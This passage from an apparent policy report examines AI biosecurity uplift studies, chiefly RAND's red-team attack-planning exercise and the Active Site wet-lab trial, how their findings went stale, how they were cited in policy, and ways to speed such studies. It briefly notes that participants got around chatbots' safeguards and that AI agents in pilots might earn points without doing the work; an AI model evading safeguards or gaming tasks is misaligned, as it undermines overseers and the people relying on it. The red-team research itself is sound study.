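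Another possible explanation is that the novices weren't getting all they could out of the chatbots. Over the eight weeks, participants exchanged anywhere from almost no text to 1.4 million tokens with the models (a token is a word or part of one). About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped the model find the fault. But people who used the chatbots more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which suggests that more use alone wouldn't have been enough.

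A third explanation is that the mid-2025 chatbots often gave wrong advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found this by reanalysing the trial's chat records for SecureBio and RAND, so lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, including on the choice of DNA fragments, a step at which many participants had failed.

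Models give better advice now than they did in the trial, so its null result may not fully apply to 2026 models, even though the paper was published in 2026. If novices failed only because they were clumsy, better models would make little difference and the result could last for years. If they failed partly because of bad advice, some of the reason for the result has already gone. Accurate advice doesn't guarantee success at the bench, and a new trial would have to measure how much it helps.

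The null result also covers only novices. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong group to measure, because help for experts matters more and will come first. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial that tested only novices would have the same gap even if it used new models.

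### What a slow study can correct

The best argument for running slow studies is that their results can differ widely from what experts predict. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the study's result was public. The typical forecast for the AI group, 27%, was about five times the actual rate. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%, but even the superforecasters' median of 16% was about three times the actual rate.

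METR says the trial suggests that the risk from AI in biology is lower than most experts had thought from benchmark results alone. The benchmark evidence was newer and more plentiful, but the slower trial showed that experts were reading too much into it. All the models in the paper had successors by the time it appeared, yet the lesson that benchmark scores can exaggerate what novices achieve still applied.

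The result changed the respondents' views slightly. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

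The respondents expected the null result to become outdated only slowly. They thought about 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts without the reanalysis of the chat records and had just seen a surprisingly low figure, so they may have overcorrected. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a repeat found 25% success with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%.

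The trial's most durable result may be that 6.6% of the group without AI completed the core sequence. New model releases don't directly affect this figure, because that group used only the internet. METR considers it valuable because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided, and because it gives researchers a baseline if they find a larger benefit from AI in future.

The unaided success rate is uncertain, however, and could change over time. With so few successes, the true rate for similar people could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The websites that participants relied on will change, as will the amount of AI-written material on them. People who have used chatbots for years may also approach laboratory work differently without them. A new trial will still need its own unaided group, recruited at the same time and working in the same laboratory, but its organisers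 can use the old figure to choose a realistic sample size, which Active Site got wrong in its own planning.

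## How have outdated findings been used in policy debate?

Policy writers and researchers cited RAND's null result as evidence about current chatbots from January 2024 until at least June 2025. Most did not mention that the tested chatbots dated from summer 2023. Alarming results about old models have also been presented as current. But there is no clear case of a government decision that depended on an outdated finding.

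### From report to headline

RAND was the first to leave out the date of the chatbots it assessed. Mouton and colleagues limited their assessment to chatbots "as of summer 2023" in the body of the report, but the shorter texts that most people read used words like "current" and "today's", whose meaning depends on when someone reads them. The table includes RAND's online abstract and the title of its press release, as reported by DailyAI.

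| Text | How RAND dated the models |
| --- | --- |
| Report, introduction | "as of summer 2023" |
| Report, key findings | "currently" |
| Online abstract | "existing generation" |
| Press release title | "Current Artificial Intelligence" |
| Newsletter | "today's LLMs" |

RAND's newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) went out on January 25, the same day as RAND's report. By then, "today's LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots) included Google's Gemini, released in December 2023 after RAND's main red-team cells had finished.

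RAND also stated the finding more strongly in the newsletter, telling readers that existing chatbots "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack", which a null result from 12 small teams can't establish.

RAND's newsletter item ends by noting that research will remain important as the technology evolves, and Mouton told the press that later models might succeed where these had failed. But readers could not tell from these warnings that the tested models were already about six months old.

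News coverage left out more detail. DailyAI summed up the result by saying ChatGPT couldn't tell anyone anything they couldn't already Google, although RAND had never said whether ChatGPT was one of the two chatbots.

### The same study as a warning

Three months earlier, many readers had taken the study as a warning. RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) introduced the preliminary report on October 17 by suggesting that attacks which once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed with AI. *AI ramps up threat of low cost biological weapons*, a trade article that seems to draw on the preliminary version, called the results "chilling" because participants had got around the chatbots' safeguards. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that a chatbot might save an attacker some searching but wouldn't do the hard laboratory work.

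Both versions came from the same project, and RAND announced them in its newsletter 100 days apart. The preliminary report showed that chatbots would discuss attack planning, but RAND hadn't yet worked out whether they offered anything beyond what was already on the internet. The final report included that comparison, so the change in tone came from better analysis, not newer models.

Commentators still treated RAND's final report as a change of mind. DailyAI said it confirmed LeCun's view, although LeCun's point was about laboratory work and RAND had tested only planning. The two versions do show how much a study's message can depend on which one people read. Early release makes a finding more current, but in this case it also let an incomplete result circulate as a warning for three months.

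Walsh wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 2024 that RAND's conclusion might be an overstatement because the exercise measured only whether people could write a plan, which is one part of an attack. This criticism was unrelated to the models' age. Walsh made a similar criticism of an OpenAI study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates looked for information about creating a biological threat. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Critics pointed out that the gain would have been statistically significant without the correction OpenAI applied to its significance threshold.

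Walsh also asked researchers to name the models they test, so that others can work out which characteristics matter. But Walsh apparently dropped a qualifier when quoting RAND as concluding that "large language models do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor. Another writer's quotation of what looks like the same sentence begins with "current generation of".

### Into policy documents

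That other writer worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. But the first policy document to use RAND's result seems to have come from the staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created. NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024) is dated January 2024 and cites the final report, so the staff must have cited it within about a week of its publication. They wrote that "at this time" chatbots didn't significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, and that a chatbot couldn't provide the hands-on training needed for laboratory work, a claim RAND hadn't tested.

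The staff called their paper a "current snapshot" and urged developers to plan guardrails before the models became more sophisticated. A careful reader would therefore have known that the claim might become outdated, but not that the evidence was already at least five months old.

ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (April 30, 2024) used the result to argue that early regulation would have been a mistake. It listed warnings from 2023, including congressional testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" able to attack with biology. It then cited RAND, OpenAI and the commission as evidence that experts had since changed their minds.

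This doesn't work as a reply to Amodei, who was talking about the next few years. A null result for the chatbots of summer 2023 is compatible with his being right about 2026. ITIF had a stronger case when it argued that banning open-weight models in 2023 would have been an overreaction, since the best experiment on models of that period found no measurable effect.

ITIF's three sources are also less independent than they appear. The commission's sentence cites only RAND's report and a magazine article, so ITIF partly counted RAND twice. The other two sources, RAND and OpenAI, both had help from the same firm, Gryphon Scientific.

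The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handled the evidence better. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (July 2024), a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, cited RAND and OpenAI but limited the conclusion to the leading chatbots "at the time these studies were conducted". NIST gave no date, and nobody outside RAND could check whether the unnamed chatbots it tested were among the leading ones. But readers would at least know to ask which chatbots were tested and when.

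The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security did not find the studies reassuring when it commented on NIST's draft. Its *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024), dated June 2, pointed out that experts with GPT-4 had done better on all five of OpenAI's measures, though not significantly. Given how quickly models were improving, the center thought this suggested that future models might help. It added that none of the small studies had tested models deliberately trained on relevant data, such as the virology literature. The center was guessing at a trend from the same numbers ITIF used to judge the warnings of 2023.

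### The open-weight debate

An outdated null result could have done the most damage in the US debate on open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported to the White House on these models in July 2024.

In the *Public Safety* section of its report, which covers misuse, NTIA wrote that "no current models, proprietary or widely available" gave any uplift with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what the internet offers. NTIA didn't cite RAND's study for that sentence, but it cited the study four times in the surrounding pages, and few other studies had compared models with the internet. If NTIA was relying on RAND, its evidence covered two unnamed chatbots that were at least 11 months old. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B,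 its largest open-weight model, a week before the report came out. Brent and McKelvey later judged that model's guidance on a laboratory procedure accurate.

The sentence also makes a stronger claim than the text around it. Two paragraphs earlier, the officials wrote that how much open models add to other sources "remains unclear". Shortly afterwards they warned, again citing RAND, that earlier evaluations may not cover all the available models. The officials understood the limits of the evidence, but quoting only the strongest sentence leaves out their caveats.

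California's debate over a state bill, SB 1047, concerned different models from the chatbots RAND tested. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) explained that the bill covered models costing more than $100 million to train, and described its targets as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". RAND's result couldn't settle whether such a law was necessary. An alarming result about the same chatbots couldn't have settled it either, although it would have been more suggestive.

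Congressional testimony that cites the null result is harder to find. The better-documented examples, Amodei's testimony and the House hearing where speakers repeatedly brought up SecureBio's virology test, raised concerns about AI.

### A review that aged in publication

Academic publication can keep old results in circulation. Researchers from Cohere, Mistral, several universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute first released *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* in December 2024 and presented it at a conference in June 2025. They concluded that current chatbots posed no immediate risk and recommended that policymakers focus on models built for biology rather than on all general-purpose models.

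The published version supports this with four studies of planning and access to information. One tested GPT-4 and other 2023 chatbots, one tested two models that RAND did not name, one tested GPT-4 again, and one tested Claude 3. Claude 3 was the newest of these models, and it was 476 days old when the conference opened. The researchers had updated other parts of the paper, noting for example that the White House had rescinded its executive order on AI in January 2025. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed most of the virologists by the time of the conference, though perhaps too late for the researchers to include the result.

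They did list the models used in each study except RAND's, so a reader could see how old the evidence was. They also repeated the original researchers' warnings that more capable models might change the answer. But they made the evidence look stronger than it was in two ways. They wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk, but their own table lists the significance of the Claude 3 result as unclear. Like ITIF, they also quoted the biotechnology commission as agreeing with their conclusion, without mentioning that the commission was citing RAND.

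The table lists the main uses of RAND's result. The ages shown are minimums, counted from August 2023, and the age for NTIA applies only if its officials relied on RAND.

| User | Date | Claim | Age of RAND's models | What readers learned about the date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSCEB staff | January 2024 | No significant increase in risk "at this time" | 5 months | Nothing |
| ITIF | April 2024 | Experts no longer expect chatbots to add much | 8 months | The report's date, but not the models' |
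| NIST | July 2024 | Minimal assistance beyond a search engine | 11 months | That it applied to the time of the studies |
| NTIA | July 2024 | "No current models" offer uplift | 11 months | Nothing |
| *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* | June 2025 | No immediate risk from current models | 22 months | The names of the models in the other studies |

### Did anyone rerun the study?

When the final report came out, people discussing it online asked for RAND to repeat the exercise on new models, preferably before their release. RAND doesn't appear to have published a rerun.

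Other groups tested newer models using different designs. Anthropic commissioned Gryphon Scientific to test Claude 3 and reported a "minor uplift", but *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* notes that Anthropic published neither the sample size nor full details of the method. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) described tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how well GPT-4o helped people with standard laboratory tasks. The tests began in July 2024, two months after the model's launch. One of the paper's five authors was RAND's Greg McKelvey, so by the end of 2024 a RAND researcher was warning about pandemic-scale risks while others were still citing RAND as reassurance.

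The 2026 attack-planning study from Amazon and Nemesys Insights came closest to repeating RAND's study. But it involved different participants, scenarios and models, so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't show how much has changed since 2023. A rerun with RAND's scenarios and scoring, and new internet-only cells, would have measured that change much better and given people a newer study to cite.

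### Alarming results about old models

In 2025 the evidence that reached policymakers became more worrying, and some of the same habits appeared on the other side of the debate. For instance, the San Francisco Public Press' *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers* reported that year that OpenAI's "latest AI" had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. That passage doesn't name the model, which was o3, so a reader now could easily think it means a 2026 model.

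Citing results from an older model does little harm in practice when the claim is about what AI knows, because later models are generally better at biology, but it does more harm when the claim is about danger. The same article suggested that AI could help someone with little training build a biological weapon. The model's age is a smaller problem for that claim than the gap between doing well on a quiz and succeeding in a laboratory, which the Active Site trial later exposed.

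Brent and McKelvey's summary, published on December 31, 2025, is easy to misread in the same way. They wrote that "models are already capable" of guiding motivated users, but the models dated from 2024. The claim probably also understates what models can do now.

Outside biology, alarming findings can become as outdated as reassuring ones. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* gave two examples in February 2026. Oxford researchers had found that AI often gave people wrong health advice, but their participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2. A study led from Brown University had tested models including GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku and found that chatbots acting as therapists could breach ethical standards.

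The RAND and Oxford studies each found that models did a task badly, and newer models may do it better. Such findings tend to go out of date quickly, whether the weakness is good news, as with terrorism, or bad news, as with medicine. The Oxford result may stay relevant longer than the age of its models suggests, because the researchers attributed most of the errors to how people asked their questions.

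California used evidence more quickly in its second attempt at a law. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom had a group of experts write a report on frontier models. They published a draft in March 2025 and a final version in June, in which they wrote that the evidence of weapons risks had grown "even since the release of the draft". In a legislative analysis of the next bill, SB 53, the bill author's office cited the June report's "growing evidence". The state enacted SB 53 that autumn, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also described it as coming amid growing evidence of risk over the past year.

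In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted the experts' sentence, including its dates, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*. It added that several companies had announced that year that their own models posed higher biological risks. Companies issue such statements with each new model, so the statements are much more current than a think-tank study, but they are also the companies' accounts of their own products.

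### Is a dated measurement better than none?

People who rely on an old study can reasonably argue that governments have to make decisions and nobody has results for next month's model. This was a good argument in January 2024. In the main earlier experiment, Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students without scientific training ask chatbots about planning an attack. They concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible", but they had no group using only the internet, so they couldn't tell how much the chatbots added. RAND's slower study had that comparison, so it was better evidence even though the models it tested were half a year old.

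Outside studies are also worth using despite some delay because they are independent of the developers. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that without outside research the only checks on AI systems are inside the companies that build them. A lawmaker who ignored every study of a superseded model would have to rely almost entirely on the developers for information.

How much a dated result should change anyone's mind is a separate matter. Given its standard error of about 0.45 points, RAND's study would still have reported a null result roughly 80% of the time if chatbots truly improved the plans by half a point. It would have reported one about 95% of the time if they made no difference. Suppose a lawmaker thought there was a 30% chance that the chatbots of summer 2023 helped by half a point, and a 70% chance that they didn't help at all:

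chance after a null result = (0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 27%

So even on the day the cells finished, the result should have moved that lawmaker only from 30% to about 27%. This calculation is crude, and RAND's result was stronger evidence against a very large effect. But the calculation suggests that the "better than nothing" defence is correct, though fairly weak. RAND's study deserved some weight, but much less than ITIF gave it, more because the sample was small than because the models were old.

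An old study can be worse than none when people use its null result to close a question. A lawmaker who has read that today's chatbots don't increase the risk may see no reason to fund another test, while one who has no study knows that nobody has checked. NIST avoided this by limiting its claim to the time of the studies and recommending continued monitoring.

### Did any decision turn on an outdated finding?

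NTIA's review is the closest example of outdated findings being used in policy debate. According to Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, NTIA found insufficient evidence to justify restricting open model weights, and the null results on biology were part of that evidence. NTIA might have stated its finding less confidently if it had waited for a test of Llama 3.1 405B.

Newer evidence probably wouldn't have changed the officials' recommendation. They also weighed the benefits of open models for research and competition, and according to FedScoop, they advised the government to monitor the models and be ready to act if the risks grew. They would have needed strong new evidence of harm to go further, and later studies haven't clearly provided it for models of that age. Brent and McKelvey, for instance, didn't compare their conversations with Llama 3.1 405B against using the internet alone.

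The veto of SB 1047 isn't a good example of outdated findings influencing policy either, since the bill was about future models and there is no sign that RAND's result decided the veto. SB 53 drew on alarming evidence that was a few months old, but it mainly requires companies to publish their safety frameworks, which would be a modest burden if the evidence turned out to be exaggerated.

The harms people fear are still plausible. Officials might relax about a model nobody has tested, or restrict one over a fault its developer has already fixed. Such harms would be hard to detect, because a decision not to act rarely leaves a record. If a congressional aide had read RAND's newsletter in January 2024 and dropped biology from a list of hearing topics, the aide wouldn't have had to explain it to anyone.

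## How can a study be made faster without losing its value?

Researchers can save weeks by reusing tasks and simplifying the scoring, and months by publishing the main result before the full report. Most of the other remedies make a study less likely to break or go out of date while it runs, but don't shorten it.

Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 researchers and interviewed 16 who run uplift studies about what goes wrong. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and most interviewees worked at American universities and independent research institutes. Fifteen of the 16 studies they discussed were randomised trials, and the median study had 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the answers mostly reflect the problems of researchers outside those companies.

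Of the nine problems they describe, they classed only one as specific to language models: the model can change during the study without notice. If every participant gets the new version on the same day, the comparison with the other group still holds, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants get it earlier than others, people in the same group are using different models and the result is much harder to interpret. The risk of a change is low in a short laboratory task and high in a study lasting months.

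Researchers also can't simply rerun a trial on a new model. One interviewee said some reviewers ask why the team didn't try another model, as if the study were a benchmark, when that would mean recruiting new participants. Another said even the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more used to chatbots.

Developers keep building AI into everyday software, so a comparison group working "without AI" gets a little more AI help each year. Cheating is also easier than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. Anyone in an internet-only group can open a chatbot in another tab. Interviewees suggested monitoring participants, lending them restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty at the end so that people admit to cheating and the team can exclude their data.

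These problems all get worse the longer a study lasts, so a faster study is often sounder, provided the team doesn't save time by cutting tasks or participants. Paskov and colleagues list remedies suggested by interviewees but haven't tested them.

### Keeping the model fixed

Interviewees wanted developers to guarantee a snapshot for the length of a study. The guarantee has to cover the filters, the tools and the developer's hidden instructions as well as the model, because a change to any of them can change the results. A snapshot can save a team from throwing away weeks of data, though it saves no time directly. The team needs the developer's cooperation and has to ignore any better model that comes out during the study.

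How people reach the model also matters, because a model can leave ChatGPT while staying available through the API, the connection that programmers use. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o and three other models would leave ChatGPT on February 13, 15 days later. They stayed in the API. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the GPT-5.1 models left ChatGPT on March 11, about four months after their release, and also stayed in the API. API notice periods can be much longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists image models with about six months' notice.

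A team whose participants use the ordinary ChatGPT site could lose access to its model halfway through a seven-week exercise. It can lower that risk by connecting its own chat page to a specific dated version of the model in the API. A custom chat interface, like the one RAND's participants used in 2023, makes this possible.

A snapshot also has to remain available after the study so that other researchers can check the result. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers and found 5,242 that used one of the 50 most common models. In about 42% of cases, the developer had retired the model by the time of publication or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it. OpenAI has scheduled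 GPT-5, one of the newest models in the Active Site trial, for retirement on December 11, 2026, less than ten months after the trial's paper appeared.

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open-weight models for work that others must be able to repeat, with a copy stored alongside the paper. Using only open-weight models would be a serious drawback for a red-team study, since the strongest models are usually closed. Testing an open-weight model alongside the strongest closed one would at least let later researchers rerun part of the study.

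### Sharing tasks and reusing human results

Active Site spent months designing and piloting its tasks. Interviewees proposed that organisations build shared libraries of tasks, so that no single team has to pay for all of them. A team that took five tested tasks from a library could skip most of the piloting and compare its results more easily with those of earlier studies. Ethics approval and recruitment would still take as long.

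Somebody would have to keep the tasks secret, because they could otherwise end up in developers' training data and some would be too sensitive to publish. Fixed tasks also narrow what a team looks for, which is why Mouton and colleagues preferred to keep adding scenarios. A sensible compromise would be to reuse most tasks and write a few new ones for each study.

Reusing an earlier comparison group looks like it would save more time, since a team could recruit only the people who will use the new model, about half as many participants. This works well for question sets. SecureBio could test GPT-5.5 in eight days partly because it already had experts' scores on its questions.

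Reusing an earlier comparison group works badly for trials. Suppose Active Site gave a 2026 model to 77 new novices and 12 of them, or 16%, completed the core tasks. That is more than double the 6.6% success rate of the 2025 group without AI. But the 2025 group was small enough that its true rate could have been as high as about 14%, and the new recruits might be better at laboratory work. Without a new comparison group, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

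### Adding the newest model as an extra group

When a new model comes out early in a study, the team can add a group of participants who use it. Active Site instead gave GPT-5 to its existing AI group, which required no extra participants but mixed the effects of old and new models. A separate group would have kept those effects apart, but dividing the 153 participants into three groups of 51 instead of two of about 76 would have made the typical chance error in each comparison about 22% larger, in a trial that was already too small. Keeping the same precision would have taken about 76 more people.

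People who join in week five have less time and may differ from those who signed up at the start, so the organisers would have to assign some of them to the comparison group too. Adding an extra group is therefore realistic mainly when the organisers have reserved places in advance and set a rule for which release justifies using them.

Some comparisons could cost almost nothing because developers often release a product to some customers before others. One interviewee pointed out that researchers could compare the two groups, as long as the release order doesn't depend on customers' skill or motivation. This could work for studies of programmers or office workers, but not for studies of attack planning, because hardly any customers plan attacks.

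### Scoring by correspondence

Mouton and colleagues suggested that RAND's experts score plans separately and discuss only the big disagreements, which might let a study finish a few weeks sooner.

But discussing only the disputed plans could bias the result, because those plans would probably lose points that the others kept. RAND's formal scoring process lowered the plans' scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the 0.22-point gap between the cells with and without a chatbot. A team could avoid this bias by sending every expert the others' written reasons for every plan and asking them all to score again.

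Mouton and colleagues also suggested giving participants background information or some initial ideas for a plan at the start. Participants would then need fewer hours, and the cells would differ less in how they understood the task. One internet-only cell, for example, spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. However, a chatbot may be most useful for finding background information, so giving that information to everyone could hide some of the benefit the study is meant to measure.

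### Automated grading

An automated grader is a language model that uses a marking guide to score answers to questions. Persaud and colleagues built one at RAND because expert graders are slow and expensive. They had 11 models answer factual questions about biology and write instructions for common laboratory techniques, and the grader scored the instructions against the team's marking guides.

In preliminary checks, the grader did as well as human experts. Persaud and colleagues concluded that researchers may be able to automate tests for dangerous abilities, but warned that the grader's accuracy needs more rigorous study before anyone draws firm conclusions. They planned to add techniques and questions and to improve the marking guides, including how the guides handle the order of steps.

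The grader didn't make their own report current, since GPT-4 was more than two years old by the time it came out.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study at RAND, compared five ways of building a grader on student essays, attempts to get harmful answers out of models, and two sets of biology tasks. One of the biology sets was 48 answers from the earlier project, which three biologists with doctorates had marked. The simplest approach, a single request containing the whole marking guide, generally worked best. The table shows how far this approach's scores were from the biologists' on those 48 answers, as a share of the marking scale.

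| Grader | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26% |
| Three people with little biology training | 19% |

The human graders needed about four hours to mark the answers. Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 took less than a thousandth of the time and money. Its lead over the human graders shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for differences between individual graders. They recommend checking automated graders against experts before using them to replace or support non-experts.

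A think tank would need a stronger result than this to replace its experts. All 48 answers came from one small model, Mistral-7B, and mistakes may be harder to spot in the longer, more expert answers that newer models write. The report also describes its graders as "current closed-weight frontier models" or smaller versions of them, although OpenAI had replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as its leading model in August 2025. A team can switch to a newer grader in minutes, but it would have to repeat the check against experts.

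### Why a fast grader doesn't replace a trial with people

An automated grader scores what a model writes, while an uplift study measures what people accomplish with the model. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, calls human uplift studies the gold standard for measuring how useful a science assistant is. Participants can work on the exact task of interest, with the equipment it needs. Automated scores of the chatbots' answers to well-written questions would probably not have predicted that most of Active Site's novices would fail in the laboratory.

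A team running a study like RAND's could use an automated grader to score participants' plans. This could save the experts' time, but it might skew the result. Dev and colleagues note that language models used as judges can favour their own writing. Cells with a chatbot would probably hand in more machine-written text than the others, so automated grading might show a benefit that human experts wouldn't find. Some models might also refuse to read attack plans, and a team may not want to send such plans to an AI company. It would be safer to have the grader score every plan and have experts mark a random sample without knowing its scores.

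### AI help with piloting, analysis and writing

The interviewee who worked at an AI company suggested using AI agents as extra participants in pilot studies. Agents could work through a computer-based task quickly and expose confusing instructions or ways to earn points without doing the work. They would be much less useful for judging how hard people will find a task, which Active Site misjudged.

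AI could probably save more time after the exercise. Active Site's participants sent roughly 60,000 prompts, and a model could pick out the conversations most likely to contain wrong advice so that researchers read those first. The researchers would still have to read a random sample of the rest to find out what the model had missed.

Iacono wrote the audit of 40 papers in two days with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which proposed papers, compared dates, checked calculations and drafted passages. Iacono didn't compare this with working unaided, so the time saved is unknown. Iacono warns that an incorrect date can pass quickly from the search into the calculations and text, and that criticism from an AI model isn't independent validation. For a think tank, faster drafting would help only if reviewers could keep up.

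### Rerunning key tasks on the successor

Iacono proposes a "sentinel bridge" for important claims that date quickly. Researchers would choose in advance a small set of cases that are likely to change their conclusion, such as ones the model narrowly failed. When a successor comes out, they would run only those cases on it and publish the outcome, whatever it is, as a dated supplement, leaving the original analysis unchanged.

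Repeating a test on newer models suits benchmarks best, but a version of it could work for studies with people. RAND couldn't easily have brought 45 participants back for another round, but it could have put some of their questions to a newer chatbot and asked the biologists whether the answers had improved. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar with Active Site's chat records and found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If the organisers had tried this on new models during the six months before publication, they might have warned readers that one reason for the null result was already weakening.

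A rerun like this should take days or weeks, and most of it can happen while colleagues review the draft. A team that needs defence clearance should finish the rerun before submitting the text. It is less certain how much a rerun can show, because better answers don't necessarily lead to better plans or more successful experiments. Iacono says researchers still need to find out whether small reruns predict the results of full ones.

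A team that has no time to rerun its tests can add a short note listing the successor models released since testing and the conclusions they might affect. Iacono's paper has one, dated July 27, 2026, which mentions two Google models released after the audit's July 17 cutoff.

### Publishing the main result early

Publishing the main result early probably saves the most time. In the example of a model that is 275 days old at publication, 125 of those days go to writing, review and clearance. If the team published a short note on the main comparison 40 days after scoring the results, the model would be 190 days old. With a new model every 56 days, it would be 3.4 releases behind instead of 4.9.

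Active Site could probably have published a note in autumn 2025, when GPT-5 was two or three months old instead of six, since its main finding needed only one standard test. The advisory board would still have had to approve the text.

People may mistake an incomplete result for the answer, as many did with RAND's preliminary report of October 2023. A preliminary release should include the comparison that the study was designed to make, but the chat logs, extra statistical models and policy discussion can come later. Iacono similarly recommends publishing a dated preprint with its data first, and a reviewed article later for the claims that should last.

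### Writing findings that don't go stale

Some remedies take almost no effort. Researchers can report the exact model version, the test dates and how participants accessed the model, but they seldom do. Few of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor audited give test dates. Many newer models can reason at length before answering, which can greatly change their scores, but only 21.2% of full papers on such models stated whether this feature was on.

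RAND withheld the names of the two chatbots it tested, but it could still have published the month each one was released. Researchers with more sensitive details can give them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

Think tanks can also report their findings in the past tense, with a date. RAND's newsletter, which described "today's LLMs", could have said that in 2023, small teams using either of two chatbots wrote no better attack plans than teams using only the internet. That sentence would still be accurate now. The date should appear in the abstract, press release and newsletter as well as the report.

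### Does anyone use the checklists?

Reporting checklists would make these habits more routine. One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports on uplift studies often leave out whether participants had a day or a week and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in depth.

Gringras and Salahshoor wrote VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test a named model on a practical task. It is meant to add the model's version and settings to the standards that medical researchers already use. They also built a web tool that looks up how far behind the frontier a paper's models were. They published VERSIO-AI in 2026 as a draft open for comment. They list six articles as good examples, but this doesn't mean the articles' writers used the checklist.

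*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts, for how AI developers report results on chemical and biological benchmarks. A developer that follows it states the exact model version, which safeguards were on, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with people. The developer also reports how much time it allowed for interpreting the results before release, and predicts how models will do on the test in the near future. The paper includes a three-page template, and outsiders can use the same criteria to grade a developer's report. STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. Its advice on uplift studies is preliminary and appears in an appendix.

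Neither checklist seems to be in wide use, and no think tank appears to have applied either one to a red-team study. At RAND, Dev and colleagues adapted a different checklist, published in 2025, for reporting how people perform on the tests given to models, and filled it in for their non-expert graders. Kevin Wei helped write that checklist and is one of the RAND report's authors, so RAND's use of it is weak evidence that the practice is spreading.

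Gringras and Salahshoor want journal editors to enforce the VERSIO-AI checklist and funders to require it for grants. Editors have little influence over think tanks, which publish their own reports, but donors pay for much of this work and could ask for a completed checklist with each study. RAND could also add the checklist to its existing quality review.

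## What standing arrangements exist or are proposed?

A standing arrangement is a permanent team, contract or schedule for testing each new generation of models. Its main advantage is that the slow preparation is needed only once. A team that already has funding, tasks, experts and access terms can start on a new model within days, whereas RAND and Active Site had to arrange most of that for a single study.

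Governments and specialist nonprofits run the arrangements that exist. The table compares them with two proposed ones.

| Arrangement | Speed | Depth | Independence | Freedom to publish | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trials twice a year (proposed) | Months after testing | People attempt realistic tasks for weeks | Strong if testers use public models | Strong | Undecided |
| UK AI Security Institute | Before release | A few days per model | Needs developers' consent | Publishes tools and research | British government |
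| US testing center | Before release, if developers agree | Limited by a small budget | Staff report informally to the White House | Has stopped publishing | US government |
| METR staff working inside developers | From the day of launch to about four months | Internal data and interviews | Needs developers' consent | Developers can require redactions | Mostly METR |
| FFRDCs as assessors (proposed) | Adds a step to government review | Classified cybersecurity tests | Independent of developers but not of government | Probably little | US government |

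None of them does well on every point. The fast ones depend on developers' consent, and the more independent ones exist only as proposals.

### A trial every six months

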